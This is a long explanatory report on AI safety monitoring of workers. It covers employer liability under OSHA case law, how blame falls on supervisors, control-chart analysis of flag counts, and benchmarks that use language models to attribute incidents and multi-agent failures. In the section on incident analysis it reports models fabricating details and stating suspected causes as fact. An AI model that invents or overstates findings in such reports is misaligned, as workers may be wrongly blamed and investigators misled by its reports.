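| Automatic warnings work without coaching | No clear effect in the controlled trial; mixed results elsewhere | Not shown, except perhaps for seat belts |
| Fewer flags mean fewer injuries | Seven collisions in one study, and vendors' own figures | Likely for seat belts, not shown for most flags |
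| Behaviour-based safety reduces injuries | 13 studies, 12 of them without a control group | Weak, but all in the same direction |
| Monitoring raises the risk of accidents | One survey at a single point in time | A small association that varies by country |
| Employers coach workers when they could fix hazards | Amazon's internal documents | Individual cases |
| Fear of discipline hides injuries | The accusation against DuPont | Individual cases |
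| Monitoring leads employers to fix fewer hazards | The fleet trials didn't publish any count of repairs | Not measured in these trials |

The electronic logging mandate is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether monitoring draws effort away from hazards, but the risk seems to have moved from one driving offence to another. That doesn't show whether drivers' employers, or the warehouses that kept them waiting, did less about the delays.

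## Who is held liable when a monitor keeps the record

An American employer facing a fine over a missing harness can argue that the worker broke a rule the company had done its best to enforce. Lawyers call this defence unpreventable employee misconduct, and a log of flags and warnings helps the employer prove it. The same log can also be evidence that the employer knew about a hazard and left it in place, so liability depends heavily on what the employer did after each flag.

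### The misconduct defence

OSHA issues the fines and has to show that a safety standard applied, that the employer broke it, that a worker had access to the hazard, and that the employer knew of the violation or could have known with reasonable diligence. Employers who disagree can go to the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). If OSHA makes its case there, the employer can still avoid liability by proving the misconduct defence. OSHRC's 2020 decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Cooper/T. Smith Corporation* lists the defence's four elements.

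| What the employer must prove | Usual evidence | What a monitor can add |
|---|---|---|
| It had a rule that would have prevented the violation | Safety manual | Little |
| It adequately communicated the rule | Training records, short safety briefings | Training clips sent after a flag |
| It took reasonable steps to discover violations | Inspections | Constant checking, with times and places |
| It enforced the rule when it found violations | Disciplinary records | A list of flags with the warning that followed each |

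In the Cooper/T. Smith case, a shipyard supervisor and a fitter were replacing part of a ladder inside a barge's tank without fall protection, and the supervisor fell eight or nine feet. The first judge accepted the misconduct defence. The commissioners reversed the decision because the company had no written evidence of disciplining anyone over safety before the accident. Workers had received oral reprimands, but the commission rarely accepts those on their own.

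The commissioners also held it against the company that it still hadn't disciplined the supervisor eight months after the fall. The company said it wanted him to recover first. The commissioners called this understandable, but they excuse such delays only when an employer can document earlier discipline. The decision gives companies good reason to start writing people up early. Construction Executive's *The Defense of Unpreventable Employee Misconduct* similarly advises employers to discipline workers consistently and promptly, and to document it.

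Other employers fail on the third element, taking effective steps to detect violations. In a case about a trench dug by the contractor J.D. Abrams, a judge accepted that the company had adequate rules and had communicated them, but not that it had taken such steps, according to JD Supra. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, rejected the company's challenge. A camera that checks every harness all day would be strong evidence on this point.

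### One contractor on two roofs

Elmer W. Davis, a roofing company in Rochester, New York, won with the misconduct defence in 2023 and lost with it in 2024, before the same judge.

The win, in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Elmer W. Davis, Inc.*, concerned two experienced roofers repairing seams on a 15-foot-high roof with no edge protection. Because the roof was less than 50 feet wide, OSHA's standard let the company rely on a lookout, who watches colleagues and warns them about the edge. The company's own rule said lookouts must do nothing else, but this one started scooping cement for his colleague. A passing OSHA inspector photographed him with his back to the edge and his hood up.

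A company's safety director arrived with his phone filming from his chest pocket and recorded two workers explaining that the lookout had stopped watching and started helping. At the hearing, both workers said they had done nothing wrong. The judge gave that testimony no weight, partly because of the recording and partly because each man had signed a disciplinary notice. A delivery driver who signs a digital write-up just to get back on the road could have later testimony discounted in the same way.

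The company proved the rest from its files. It had trained both men on the use of lookouts three days earlier. Its safety staff could locate any crew by GPS and inspect it, and it had disciplined workers about 83 times since 2013. The judge cancelled the $4,566 citation, and the company suspended both men for a week.

The workers had broken a rule they understood. But the standard allowed a lookout, so the judge didn't need to ask why the company hadn't put up a rail or supplied harnesses. OSHA had called lookouts the "least acceptable option" for protecting people from falls. The company chose a measure that depended entirely on one man's attention, and when his attention lapsed, the workers bore the consequences.

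OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Elmer W. Davis, Inc.* (2024) concerned a taller roof, 40 feet up, that did have guardrails. A worker squeezed through a gap of about seven inches between two rails to signal to a crane operator. The foreman was less than 100 feet away and said he hadn't seen it. The judge accepted this but found he should have seen it, because the inspector had spotted the worker from a car. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and a foreman's constructive knowledge counts as the company's.

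The misconduct defence failed largely because the foreman had never disciplined anyone in five years. When he saw an unsafe act, he talked to the worker and corrected it on the spot. Under a just culture, that's the right response to most slips, but the judge reasoned that it left his crew with no reason to worry about discipline. In addition, the company could document only one inspection of his sites, nearly three years earlier, and he had got a question about lookouts wrong in a safety test. He had also approved a ladder that was too short, apparently because there was no longer one on site. The penalties totalled $16,782.

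Neither case involved automatic flags, and a single judge's ruling doesn't bind the commission. Still, they show what an employer could gain or lose from a log. Suppose a roofing contractor's cameras record 1,000 harness flags in a year and its supervisors issue 40 written warnings. OSHA's lawyer can ask about the other 960. The contractor could protect itself by issuing many more warnings or by setting the software to record less. It could also install guardrails, which would remove the hazard and most of the flags. But where the standard accepts harnesses instead, the contractor can meet all four elements without guardrails.

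Too many flags can defeat the defence. Judges also call it "unforeseeable" misconduct, and if the monitor has flagged thirty roofers for unclipping at the same corner, it is hard to call the thirty-first case unforeseeable. The commission has rejected the defence where workers widely ignored repeated oral warnings. An employer whose log shows such a pattern would do better to find out what is wrong with the corner.

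### Flags as evidence that the employer knew

*Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, explains how the log can be used against its clients. If predictive software repeatedly marks one zone of a site as high-risk for falls and the company adds no controls, an injured worker could argue that the company knowingly tolerated the hazard. Where the law allows punitive damages, the repeated warnings could support a claim of conscious disregard for safety, and awards can reach tens of millions of dollars.

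Opposing lawyers can ask for alert logs, risk scores, dashboards and internal messages, and can ask who changed the alert settings. An employer who lowers the sensitivity to reduce noise without recording why may be accused of wilful blindness. If the system overwrites its records after an accident, the employer may be accused of destroying evidence. If the employer uses the software only on flagship projects, a worker hurt on a smaller site can say that the employer withheld a protection it had. The employer's duty doesn't depend on what the software detects, so a missing alert is no excuse.

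These are arguments that plaintiffs may make, not rulings on AI alerts, and the firm sells the kind of advice it says employers need. But the arguments follow from the ordinary law on employer knowledge. In the second roofing case, the worker stood beyond the rails for at least three minutes, and the judge found it a close question whether the foreman should have noticed. A stored flag would have made it much easier for OSHA to prove employer knowledge.

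An ordinary camera helped prove what an employer knew at a steel mill in Sayreville, New Jersey. In May 2022, a worker went behind a rolling machine to adjust it without locking the power off. An operator in the control room switched the machine back on, and it pulled the worker in and killed him. The mill's camera had filmed the minutes before his death. According to the timeline in SAFTENG's *OSHRC affirms LOTO Citations in mill worker's death*, the shift supervisor stood within arm's length of the worker, talked to him, and watched him squeeze through to the back with a long wrench.

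The company, Commercial Metals, argued that it neither knew nor should have known that the worker had skipped the lockout. OSHRC's judge found that the supervisor had known and that his knowledge counted as the company's. The supervisor testified at the hearing that he had assumed the worker had gone to lock the machine, but the judge gave more weight to his earlier sworn statement that nothing in particular had made him think so. The video was proof of what the supervisor saw but couldn't establish intent. WorkCompCentral's *Judge* (2024) reports that the judge cut the proposed fine by more than 80% because the government hadn't shown that the violations were intentional.

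Trucking companies mostly talk about footage that clears their drivers, as do the executives quoted in Fleet Maintenance's *Fleets embrace AI dashcams as best defense against 'sue-happy' society*. The head of a company that sells camera maintenance says an audit of one fleet's 3,000 dashcams found that 16.7% were not working, and that crashes involving trucks without working cameras cost the fleet $2 million more in total. His business gives him an interest in that figure.

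Footage can also count against a fleet. Jeff Martin of the camera company Lytx told the magazine that footage provides an instant reconstruction of a crash, and "that's when you end up settling". A fleet whose own video shows its driver looking at a phone has a strong reason to settle before a jury sees it. The cases that damage fleets most may therefore never produce a public ruling.

### Liability along a chain of contracts

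In most of the United States, injured employees can claim workers' compensation regardless of fault. In return, they generally can't sue their own employer for negligence, though they can often sue other companies involved in the work. In some states, an insurer can reduce or refuse compensation if a worker wilfully failed to use safety equipment, and a monitor's log of earlier harness flags could support that argument. In a lawsuit against the main contractor, the worker's lawyer would look for flags showing an open edge.

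OSHA can also cite a company that controls a building site for hazards to another company's workers. In a case published by FindLaw involving the home builder Century, a subcontractor's crane could operate within 20 feet of power lines. The judge found that a Century manager had probably stopped by that morning and seen where the crane was. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Century knew of the violation and owed a duty of care to the subcontractor's workers. A main contractor whose own cameras watch every subcontractor, in every zone and all day, is in a similar position to that manager.

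In trucking, federal safety regulations treat an owner-operator as the carrier's employee while driving, so the carrier can't avoid its duties by calling the driver a contractor. Liability may now also extend to companies that arrange freight. According to Transflo's *The $604 Million Question*, a Dallas jury returned a $604 million verdict in summer 2026 against one such company, C.H. Robinson, along with a carrier and a driver. The driver had run into stopped traffic in Mississippi in 2021, and the crash and fire killed him and three other people. He had falsified his logs and kept driving after telling his carrier he was sick.

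Transflo, a trucking technology vendor that promotes dashcams, links the verdict to *Montgomery*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision in May 2026 that Transflo says exposed brokers and carriers to much greater liability. In this crash, the warning came from the driver's own message that he was sick, not from a camera. A carrier that receives repeated drowsiness flags about a driver and keeps assigning him loads could be in much the same position.

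Liability is harder to assign for Amazon's deliveries. Contractors employ the drivers and decide on discipline, but Amazon set the flag thresholds and the weekly score that affects what contractors earn. A crash victim or a union can use those facts to argue that Amazon controls the work. In 2024, a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board concluded that Amazon was a joint employer of drivers at a contractor in Palmdale, California, though that dispute was about bargaining rights, not crashes. Closer supervision of drivers strengthens such arguments, so Amazon has a legal reason to leave coaching and warnings to its contractors.

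### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or bought it. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators took much of the blame although a panel light had misled them about a stuck valve.

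Suppose a site supervisor receives 300 alerts in a ten-hour shift. If each takes a minute to open and judge, the alerts alone would fill five hours. Most are about helmets. At 2:15 p.m., one shows an open roof edge, but the supervisor is dealing with a delivery and doesn't open it. At 3:40 p.m., a roofer falls. The investigator finds a single unread alert with the supervisor's name beside it, which looks impossible to miss because the investigator already knows about the fall.

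Other people decided to put alerts about helmets and open edges in the same list, to have the supervisor handle deliveries too, and to have nobody else read the alerts. Morgan Lewis warns that when systems generate hundreds of alerts in a shift, the volume can hide critical risks. It advises companies to give supervisors the final say and to document safety decisions as human decisions. This advice is legally sound because an employer can't hand its duty to software. But if the supervisor has authority on paper and no time to use it, the documents mainly record whom to blame.

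The law on employer knowledge gives the supervisor some protection. OSHA fines the company, and what the supervisor knew or should have known counts as the company's knowledge. As the judge explained in OSHRC's 2023 roofing decision, an employer that blames a supervisor's misconduct also has a heavier burden, because it must prove that it trained and supervised that person properly and did everything feasible to avoid the accident. An employer that gave a supervisor a list of 300 alerts a day would find that hard to prove. These rules don't stop the company from dismissing the supervisor, however.

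The supervisor at the steel mill fits Elish's idea only in part. He had held the job for about a month, and the company had given him no extra training when it promoted him. Lights on the wall showed whether each machine was locked out, and he said nobody had taught him what the colours meant. The judge didn't believe he was unaware of them, since a large sign nearby explained the colours. He also had more control than the supervisor with 300 alerts, because he was standing next to the worker and could have asked. Better training might still have prompted him to ask.

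### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Jurors, managers and colleagues also judge these cases, so it matters how people tend to distribute blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants on harm caused by AI decisions. Participants heavily blamed both the designers and the users of the systems. They blamed designers more when the decision seemed unfair and users more when it seemed more harmful.

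Neither factor had much effect on blame for the AI itself. Participants who thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame blamed the AI as much as they blamed the humans, and the others didn't blame it. A simple explanation from the AI didn't change how much blame anyone received. An openly discriminatory explanation increased blame for the designers and users but not for the AI.

The earlier experiments that Lima and colleagues review had mixed results. In one on bail decisions, people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally. In most of the research, people blame automated systems more than they would a vending machine but less than they would a person. They blame systems that act on their own more than those that rely on human input, and in an early study, they blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

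If these findings carry over to worksites, a fatal accident would increase the blame on whoever was using the monitor. Describing the monitor as only an aid to human judgement could also shift blame from the software to the supervisor. But the studies concerned harmful decisions, not missed alerts, and "user" could mean either the company that bought the system or the supervisor who reads it. An experiment could separate blame on the company from blame on the supervisor by describing the same fall to mock jurors and varying only the number of alerts the supervisor had received that day.

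### American rules on retaliation, footage and quotas

The United States still relies mostly on older rules to protect monitored workers. OSHA's record-keeping regulation forbids employers to punish people for reporting an injury, and the federal safety statute protects those who complain about hazards. The statute gives workers only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. Employers may still discipline someone for the unsafe act that led to an injury if they would discipline an uninjured worker the same way for that act.

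A flag log can show whether an employer disciplines injured workers for violations it ignores in others. If the cameras recorded 60 people without harnesses in a month and only the one who fell got a warning, the worker has good evidence of retaliation, and the company's misconduct defence looks weak. An employer can fix both problems by warning all 60, which is fairer to the injured worker but may still leave the crew with nowhere to clip on. It could also make people more reluctant to report injuries, because they would expect someone to check the video.

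Workers may not be able to get the log or the video. HR Daily Advisor's *To See or Not to See* describes a labour board decision involving a Miami casino, under which a disciplined worker may, in some circumstances, have a right to relevant surveillance footage. The case involved a union employee, and drivers without a union usually have no comparable right to request a clip before a manager acts on it.

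States have gone further on the pace of warehouse work. California, New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon are among the states that require large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas. Their laws generally prohibit quotas that leave no time for meal, rest or toilet breaks, and let workers request their own speed data. Washington used its law to fine the Safeway warehouse that timed breaks to the minute. These laws place the duty on the employer, who sets the pace. But a quota can leave time for every break and still strain people's backs, so these laws wouldn't settle the dispute over Amazon's picking rates.

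### Europe's delay and New South Wales's new duty

The EU's AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A camera system that links harness alerts to named workers and feeds into their appraisals would probably qualify, while one that only reports open edges probably wouldn't. Employers who use a high-risk system must tell workers and their representatives beforehand and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If regulators take the support requirement seriously, one supervisor with 300 alerts to review and a delivery schedule to meet wouldn't satisfy it.

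These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that, Cooley reports, entered into force on July 27. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written before the final adoption, lists employee evaluation among the uses that moved to the 2027 date. The amendments also add new prohibited practices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety purposes.

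Until December 2027, most monitored workers in the EU must rely on data protection law and national rules. People who work through digital platforms, such as many food couriers, should get more protection sooner. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put a separate directive into national law. The directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

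A new law in New South Wales, Australia, treats the software itself as a safety risk. It covers any "digital work system", meaning an algorithm, AI, automation or online platform. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, businesses will have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that using such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. When the system allocates work, a business must also assess and control risks including excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, according to the legal journal LSJ. The law firm Holding Redlich says the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm assigns the work, which would make it harder for a delivery contractor to blame its client's software.

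The law would also let people with safety entry permits, typically union officials, require a business to help them inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach. They would have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. They could then examine how the system sets the pace of work as well as whom it flags.

The Act received assent on February 18, 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines on the inspection power took effect that day. In April, after publishing those guidelines, the regulator still listed the main duties as awaiting proclamation. Holding Redlich reads the Act differently and says the main duties can start without the guidelines.

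## How to tell a worker's error from a faulty workplace in monitoring data

A court usually looks at one incident at a time, but an employer that uses AI monitoring can compare hundreds of flags. The comparison often shows whether a problem comes from one worker or from the workplace.

Quality engineers distinguish two kinds of variation in results. *Common-cause variation* comes from the system everyone works in, including the layout, equipment and schedule, and from chance. *Special-cause variation* comes from one traceable source, such as a faulty machine, a new hire or a day of heavy rain. To reduce common-cause variation, a manager has to change the system, because correcting individuals leaves the source in place.

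### Deming's red beads

The statistician W. Edwards Deming blamed 85% of problems on the system, and he began using a demonstration of this in the early 1980s, according to the Deming Institute. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, describes a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 of them red, and a paddle with 50 hollows. Six "willing workers" take turns mixing the beads and dipping the paddle. Each has to produce 50 white beads a day because the customer refuses red ones, but the chance of doing that in one dip is roughly 1 in 70,000.

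Since 20% of the beads in the box are red, a paddle of 50 holds 10 red beads on average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. Engineers usually set *control limits* three standard deviations above and below the average, here at about 18.5 and 1.5. Fewer than one draw in 300 falls outside these limits by chance alone. A worker with 14 red beads and a worker with 6 have therefore done the job equally well, and a manager's ranking of them would reflect only chance.

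In a typical round, the best and worst of the six workers differ by about seven beads. If the manager warns the worst worker and praises the best, the worst will probably improve the next day and the best will probably do worse, so the manager may conclude that warnings work and praise doesn't. Amazon's weekly list of its slowest 5% of workers could mislead managers in the same way.

SPC for Excel's *The Red Bead Experiment* concludes that the workers in a stable process are already doing all they can. That is true in the experiment because Deming gave his workers no control over the colour of the beads they drew. Real roofers and drivers have some control, so the experiment only shows what results look like when differences between people don't matter. An employer can use control limits to check whether real flag counts look like that. The employer won't know the underlying rate of flags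 in advance but can estimate it from the results, as students do in a University of Alberta handout when they divide the total number of red beads by the 24 draws.

### Forty workers and four loading bays

Suppose a warehouse monitor flags anyone who steps into a forklift lane. Forty workers rotate equally through four loading bays and collect 200 flags in a month. For counts of separate events like these, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average.

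| Flags counted by | Average | Control limits | Actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 | 5 ± 3√5, or 0 to 11.7 | From 2 to 9 |
| Bay | 50 | 50 ± 3√50, or 28.8 to 71.2 | 140, 20, 20 and 20 |

Every worker's count is within the limits. If all forty were equally careful, their counts would usually range from about 1 to 10 by chance, so counts of nine and two are not evidence that those workers behave differently. Bay 1, with 140 flags, is far above its limit. The other three bays are below theirs only because bay 1 raises the average. Without bay 1, the average is 20, the limits are 6.6 and 33.4, and the other three bays fall within them.

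The problem is in bay 1, but the counts can't show what it is, so somebody has to go and look. Pallets may be blocking the walkway and forcing people into the lane. The camera may also be badly placed, since most flags can be false even when the software is good. If the employer could reduce bay 1's flags to the level of the other bays, the total would fall from 200 to 80. Coaching the worker with nine flags down to the average would remove four, and that worker's count would probably fall without coaching.

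A worker with 15 flags would be above the limit, and chance would rarely produce that many even among forty people. But a special cause isn't necessarily the worker's fault. The worker may be new and untrained, or may do an extra task that involves crossing the lane. The count gives the employer a reason to talk to that person before anyone else.

The limits can also miss people who really are careless. A worker who averages 10 flags a month, twice the norm, has only about a 30% chance of exceeding 11.7 in any one month. Over four months, the limit for an ordinary worker is about 33 flags, and the careless worker has roughly an 85% chance of passing it. Counting flags over several months is therefore fairer to careful workers and better at finding careless ones. The limits can also wrongly single out ordinary workers when flags come in clumps. If one awkward delivery sets off five flags for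 the same person, the square-root rule understates how much counts vary by chance, and an ordinary worker may look like a special case.

A workplace can be unsafe even when every worker's count is inside the limits. If all forty workers had around 20 flags each, none would stand out, but the whole warehouse would need attention.

### When each worker stays in one bay

The loading-bay comparison works only because the workers rotate. Suppose instead that ten workers stay in each bay, and the bays again have 140, 20, 20 and 20 flags. The workers in bay 1 average 14 flags each and the others average two, so about seven of the ten in bay 1 will exceed the limit of 11.7. A manager who sorts the report by worker rather than by bay will see seven careless people instead of a bad bay.

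Both explanations fit the figures perfectly. Moving to bay 1 might add 12 flags to anyone's total, or the ten people there might each get 12 more than their colleagues wherever they worked. Because nobody has worked in two places, no statistical method can distinguish between these explanations, even with a larger sample.

Moving a few workers between bays would help show whether the bay or the workers are at fault. Suppose five workers from bay 1 swap with five from bay 2 for a month. If bay 1 is at fault, the counts of the workers who move into it should rise from about two to about 14, and the counts of those who leave it should fall. If the workers are at fault, their counts should stay about the same after the move. The trucking companies whose crash rates stayed much the same while most of their drivers left each year offer a rough natural version of this swap, which suggests that the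 company is the source of the problem.

Managers don't usually assign people at random, though. They may put agency staff in the worst bay, or move anyone with a bad record there. Then the worker and the bay may both affect the number of flags, and the flags may have led to the assignment rather than resulted from it, as with the Amazon pickers who slowed down because they were already hurt.

### Would someone else have done the same?

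Just-culture rules address the same question when assigning blame, using a *substitution test* of whether another competent person would have done the same. If so, punishing the worker makes little sense, because the next one will probably do it too.

Organisations use the test alongside other questions. A guide from NHS Improvement, based on James Reason's work, also covers health, substance abuse and mitigating circumstances. Even when there are signs of substance abuse, it calls for a wider investigation into whether somebody could have recognised the problem earlier. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, uses a *Decision making chart* that also derives from Reason's work. Investigators who follow it check whether the instructions were available, workable and understandable, and compare the person's training and experience with those of their peers. Its categories include "system induced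 violation", for rule-breaking that is mainly due to the organisation.

An investigator normally has to imagine what a substitute would have done. In the rotating warehouse, the employer can compare each worker with 39 others who did the same job in the same bays. The average worker gets 3.5 flags in bay 1 and half a flag in each of the other bays, with equal time in each. If nearly everyone steps into the lane in bay 1, a substitute would have done the same.

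Asking whether a worker's colleagues would have done the same thing can excuse dangerous habits. If thirty drivers all text at the wheel, each of them passes this test, but texting is still dangerous, and the employer has to change the practice for everyone. Colleagues who know how an incident ended may also wrongly believe, in hindsight, that they would have been more careful. An investigator could reduce this bias by describing the situation to them without mentioning the injury.

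### Several causes can pass the same test

Unlike the substitution test, which concerns blame, the *counterfactual test* concerns cause. An investigator considers whether the outcome would still have happened without a particular factor. If it would not have, lawyers call that factor a but-for cause.

The fall from the flat roof had at least four but-for causes: the missing harness, the missing guardrail, the missing parapet and the supervisor's decision to let the crew start before the anchors arrived. So the but-for test can't show that the fall was the roofer's fault and not the contractor's.

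Checking whether fixing a single factor would have prevented an accident can also clear both the worker and the workplace. Suppose a roofer wasn't wearing a harness and the only anchor had rusted through. Wearing the harness would not have helped because the anchor would have failed, and a sound anchor would not have helped because the roofer wasn't attached to it. Neither factor counts as a cause under this test, although fixing both would have prevented the fall.

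To get from several causes to one name, an investigator needs a further rule, and the choice of rule decides the answer.

| Rule for choosing among the causes | Who it points to on the roof |
|---|---|
| The earliest mistake | The architect who left out the parapet |
| The last person whose job was to catch the mistake | The supervisor who let the crew start |
| The nearest cause that is easiest to prevent, Heinrich's rule | The roofer |
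| Whoever broke a rule | The roofer |
| Whoever could have removed the hazard | The contractor, before work began |

People seem to lean towards blaming the rule-breaker without noticing. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) summarises psychological research in which people first identify the factors without which the outcome would not have happened, then judge whoever violated a norm to be a stronger cause. Wanting to blame someone can also make people overestimate how much control that person had. Workplaces write more rules for workers than for schedules, so people who habitually look for the broken rule will tend to blame those lower in the hierarchy.

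### Language models that analyse incident reports

Employers can now give this work to software. Language models are already good at sorting reports, but deciding why something went wrong is harder. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, an OpenAI model agreed with pharmacists on whether medication was involved in 192 of 200 Swedish incident reports.

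Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four language models descriptions of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked for the root causes. The models found 69% to 80% of the causes that an expert panel had listed. Of the causes the models produced, 61% to 70% matched the panel's, though physicists accepted 77% to 92% when they judged the causes on their merits. Between 11% and 61% of the analyses, depending on the model, contained fabricated or inaccurate details, which the physicists considered mostly minor. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fabricate less.

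One of the 19 cases was a routine alert, with no harm and no breakdown in the work. One model correctly gave no root cause, but the other three supplied causes.

A stronger model can also overstate what the evidence shows. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on official investigations and found that it named the official cause in 84% of cases. But 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested, and it settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that officials had left undetermined. In one case, a small plane hit trees on take-off. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. In a workplace, the equivalent would be a report that confidently blames a roofer for taking off the harness, even though nobody had checked the anchor.

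A model can only attribute an accident to the categories its developers give it. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small model to label accidents in private and other general aviation. They kept only two of the four layers in a standard scheme, unsafe acts and the conditions immediately behind them. They argue, reasonably, that organisational factors rarely come up in private flying. The model got the complete set of labels right in 18% of cases and at least partly right in 88%. If a company used the same model on warehouse injuries, it could never label management as a cause, however accurate it was.

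Models may also repeat the habits of the people who write the reports. *Causation analysis of crane-related accident reports by utilizing ChatGPT and complex networks* covers 95 accidents in Hong Kong and lists "carelessness" and "operation error" ahead of "machine failure" among the critical factors. Carelessness is a judgement about a person, and it may have come from the original investigators. The models may also have tendencies of their own. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama models and found that the larger ones more often attributed outcomes to the person and less often to luck or the difficulty of the task. That study concerned social bias, so researchers would need to repeat it with accidents.

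### Finding the AI agent that made the mistake

The most precise measurements of automated blame come from software that judges teams of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks step by step. When a team fails, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures to the agent and step that caused them. It contains 184 failures labelled by human experts. Under its counterfactual test, an error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Several errors can pass this test, so the earliest is treated as the cause. The best methods in 2025 found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. The figures below come from somewhat different sets of failures, so they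 are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, frontier models with a simple prompt, October 2026 | 57% to 82% | 25% to 52% |
| Who&When, the DeFA method, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors, the RecordRoute method, November 2026 | Not compared here | 90.9% |
| Natural failures, the RecordRoute method, November 2026 | Not measured | 27.1% |

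The frontier-model results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and include GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the faulty step more accurately by having a model map how information passed from each step to later ones. This is fast progress for about a year and a half, but an employer who disciplined people with the same accuracy would still name the wrong person in more than a quarter of cases.

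In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 90.9% of the faulty steps when researchers had planted the errors, but 27.1% when the failures had arisen naturally. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, help explain the gap. In two of the systems with planted errors, a simple classifier that read each step on its own picked out the faulty one in 95% to 100% of cases, because the planting had left recognisable traces in the text. On another benchmark, a similar classifier correctly identified 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones.

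Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark in which the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On one common measure, a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. On a stricter measure that required exactly the right set of agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A company buying a tool that assigns fault would need to know which measure the vendor's score uses and whether the test used staged incidents.

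### What the agent results imply for judging people

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could find the step that caused a failure in work done by AI agents. The software found the right step 30% of the time when it had the full record, including each agent's instructions, and 17% of the time when it had only the agents' outputs. A clip of a roofer without a harness is similarly incomplete, because it shows what the roofer did but not what the foreman told them to do.

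Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. If a later agent was supposed to check for an error and missed it, they blame the checker, whereas under the Who&When rule the blame generally falls on whoever made the original mistake. Two accurate tools could therefore give different answers about who caused the same failure if their developers used different sets of labels.

Experts also disagree about which steps are at fault, even in software. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers marked every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations and that models do much better when the scoring allows for this. In a disciplinary decision, a confident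 answer from a model or a manager may likewise be just one of several that a competent investigator could give.

The benchmarks also tend to assume that some agent was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agents' behaviour hadn't caused the failure. That makes sense for studying agents' mistakes, but in a warehouse those 12 would be cases like the blocked walkway. A tool's score on the other 88 doesn't show how often it would blame a worker in such cases.

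Good evidence in a report does little to ensure that its conclusion is right. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), the best system scored about 76 out of 100 for grounding its explanations in evidence but 39 for locating the original error. A supervisor who checks that the quoted clip is genuine could still accept the wrong conclusion.

AI agents are easier to investigate than people in some ways. Their logs can be complete, and developers can rerun a failure with one step changed. Chen and colleagues found that such reruns raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. An investigator can't rerun a fall from a roof, but the roofer can explain that the line was too short, and the investigator can measure it. None of these benchmarks includes that kind of inquiry, so they don't show how well a model would do if it could interview the crew.

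They also present the failures one at a time. A single clip from bay 1 would show a worker stepping into the forklift lane, and a model could name that worker correctly. It would need the other 199 flags and the rota showing who had worked where to identify the bay as a possible cause.

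## Designing monitors that send each finding to whoever can fix it

The pattern in the warehouse with the bad loading bay appeared only when someone sorted the 200 flags by bay. A monitor could do that sorting before anyone sees any worker's name, then send the result to the manager who can clear the bay. Some airlines have handled their flight data in roughly this way for more than twenty years.

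### How airlines handle flight data

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes the method in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Airlines join the program voluntarily. Recorders on the aircraft sometimes store more than 2,000 kinds of measurements. Software on the ground compares these with limits the airline has chosen, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute on approach. A flight that crosses a limit produces an event, much like a flag.

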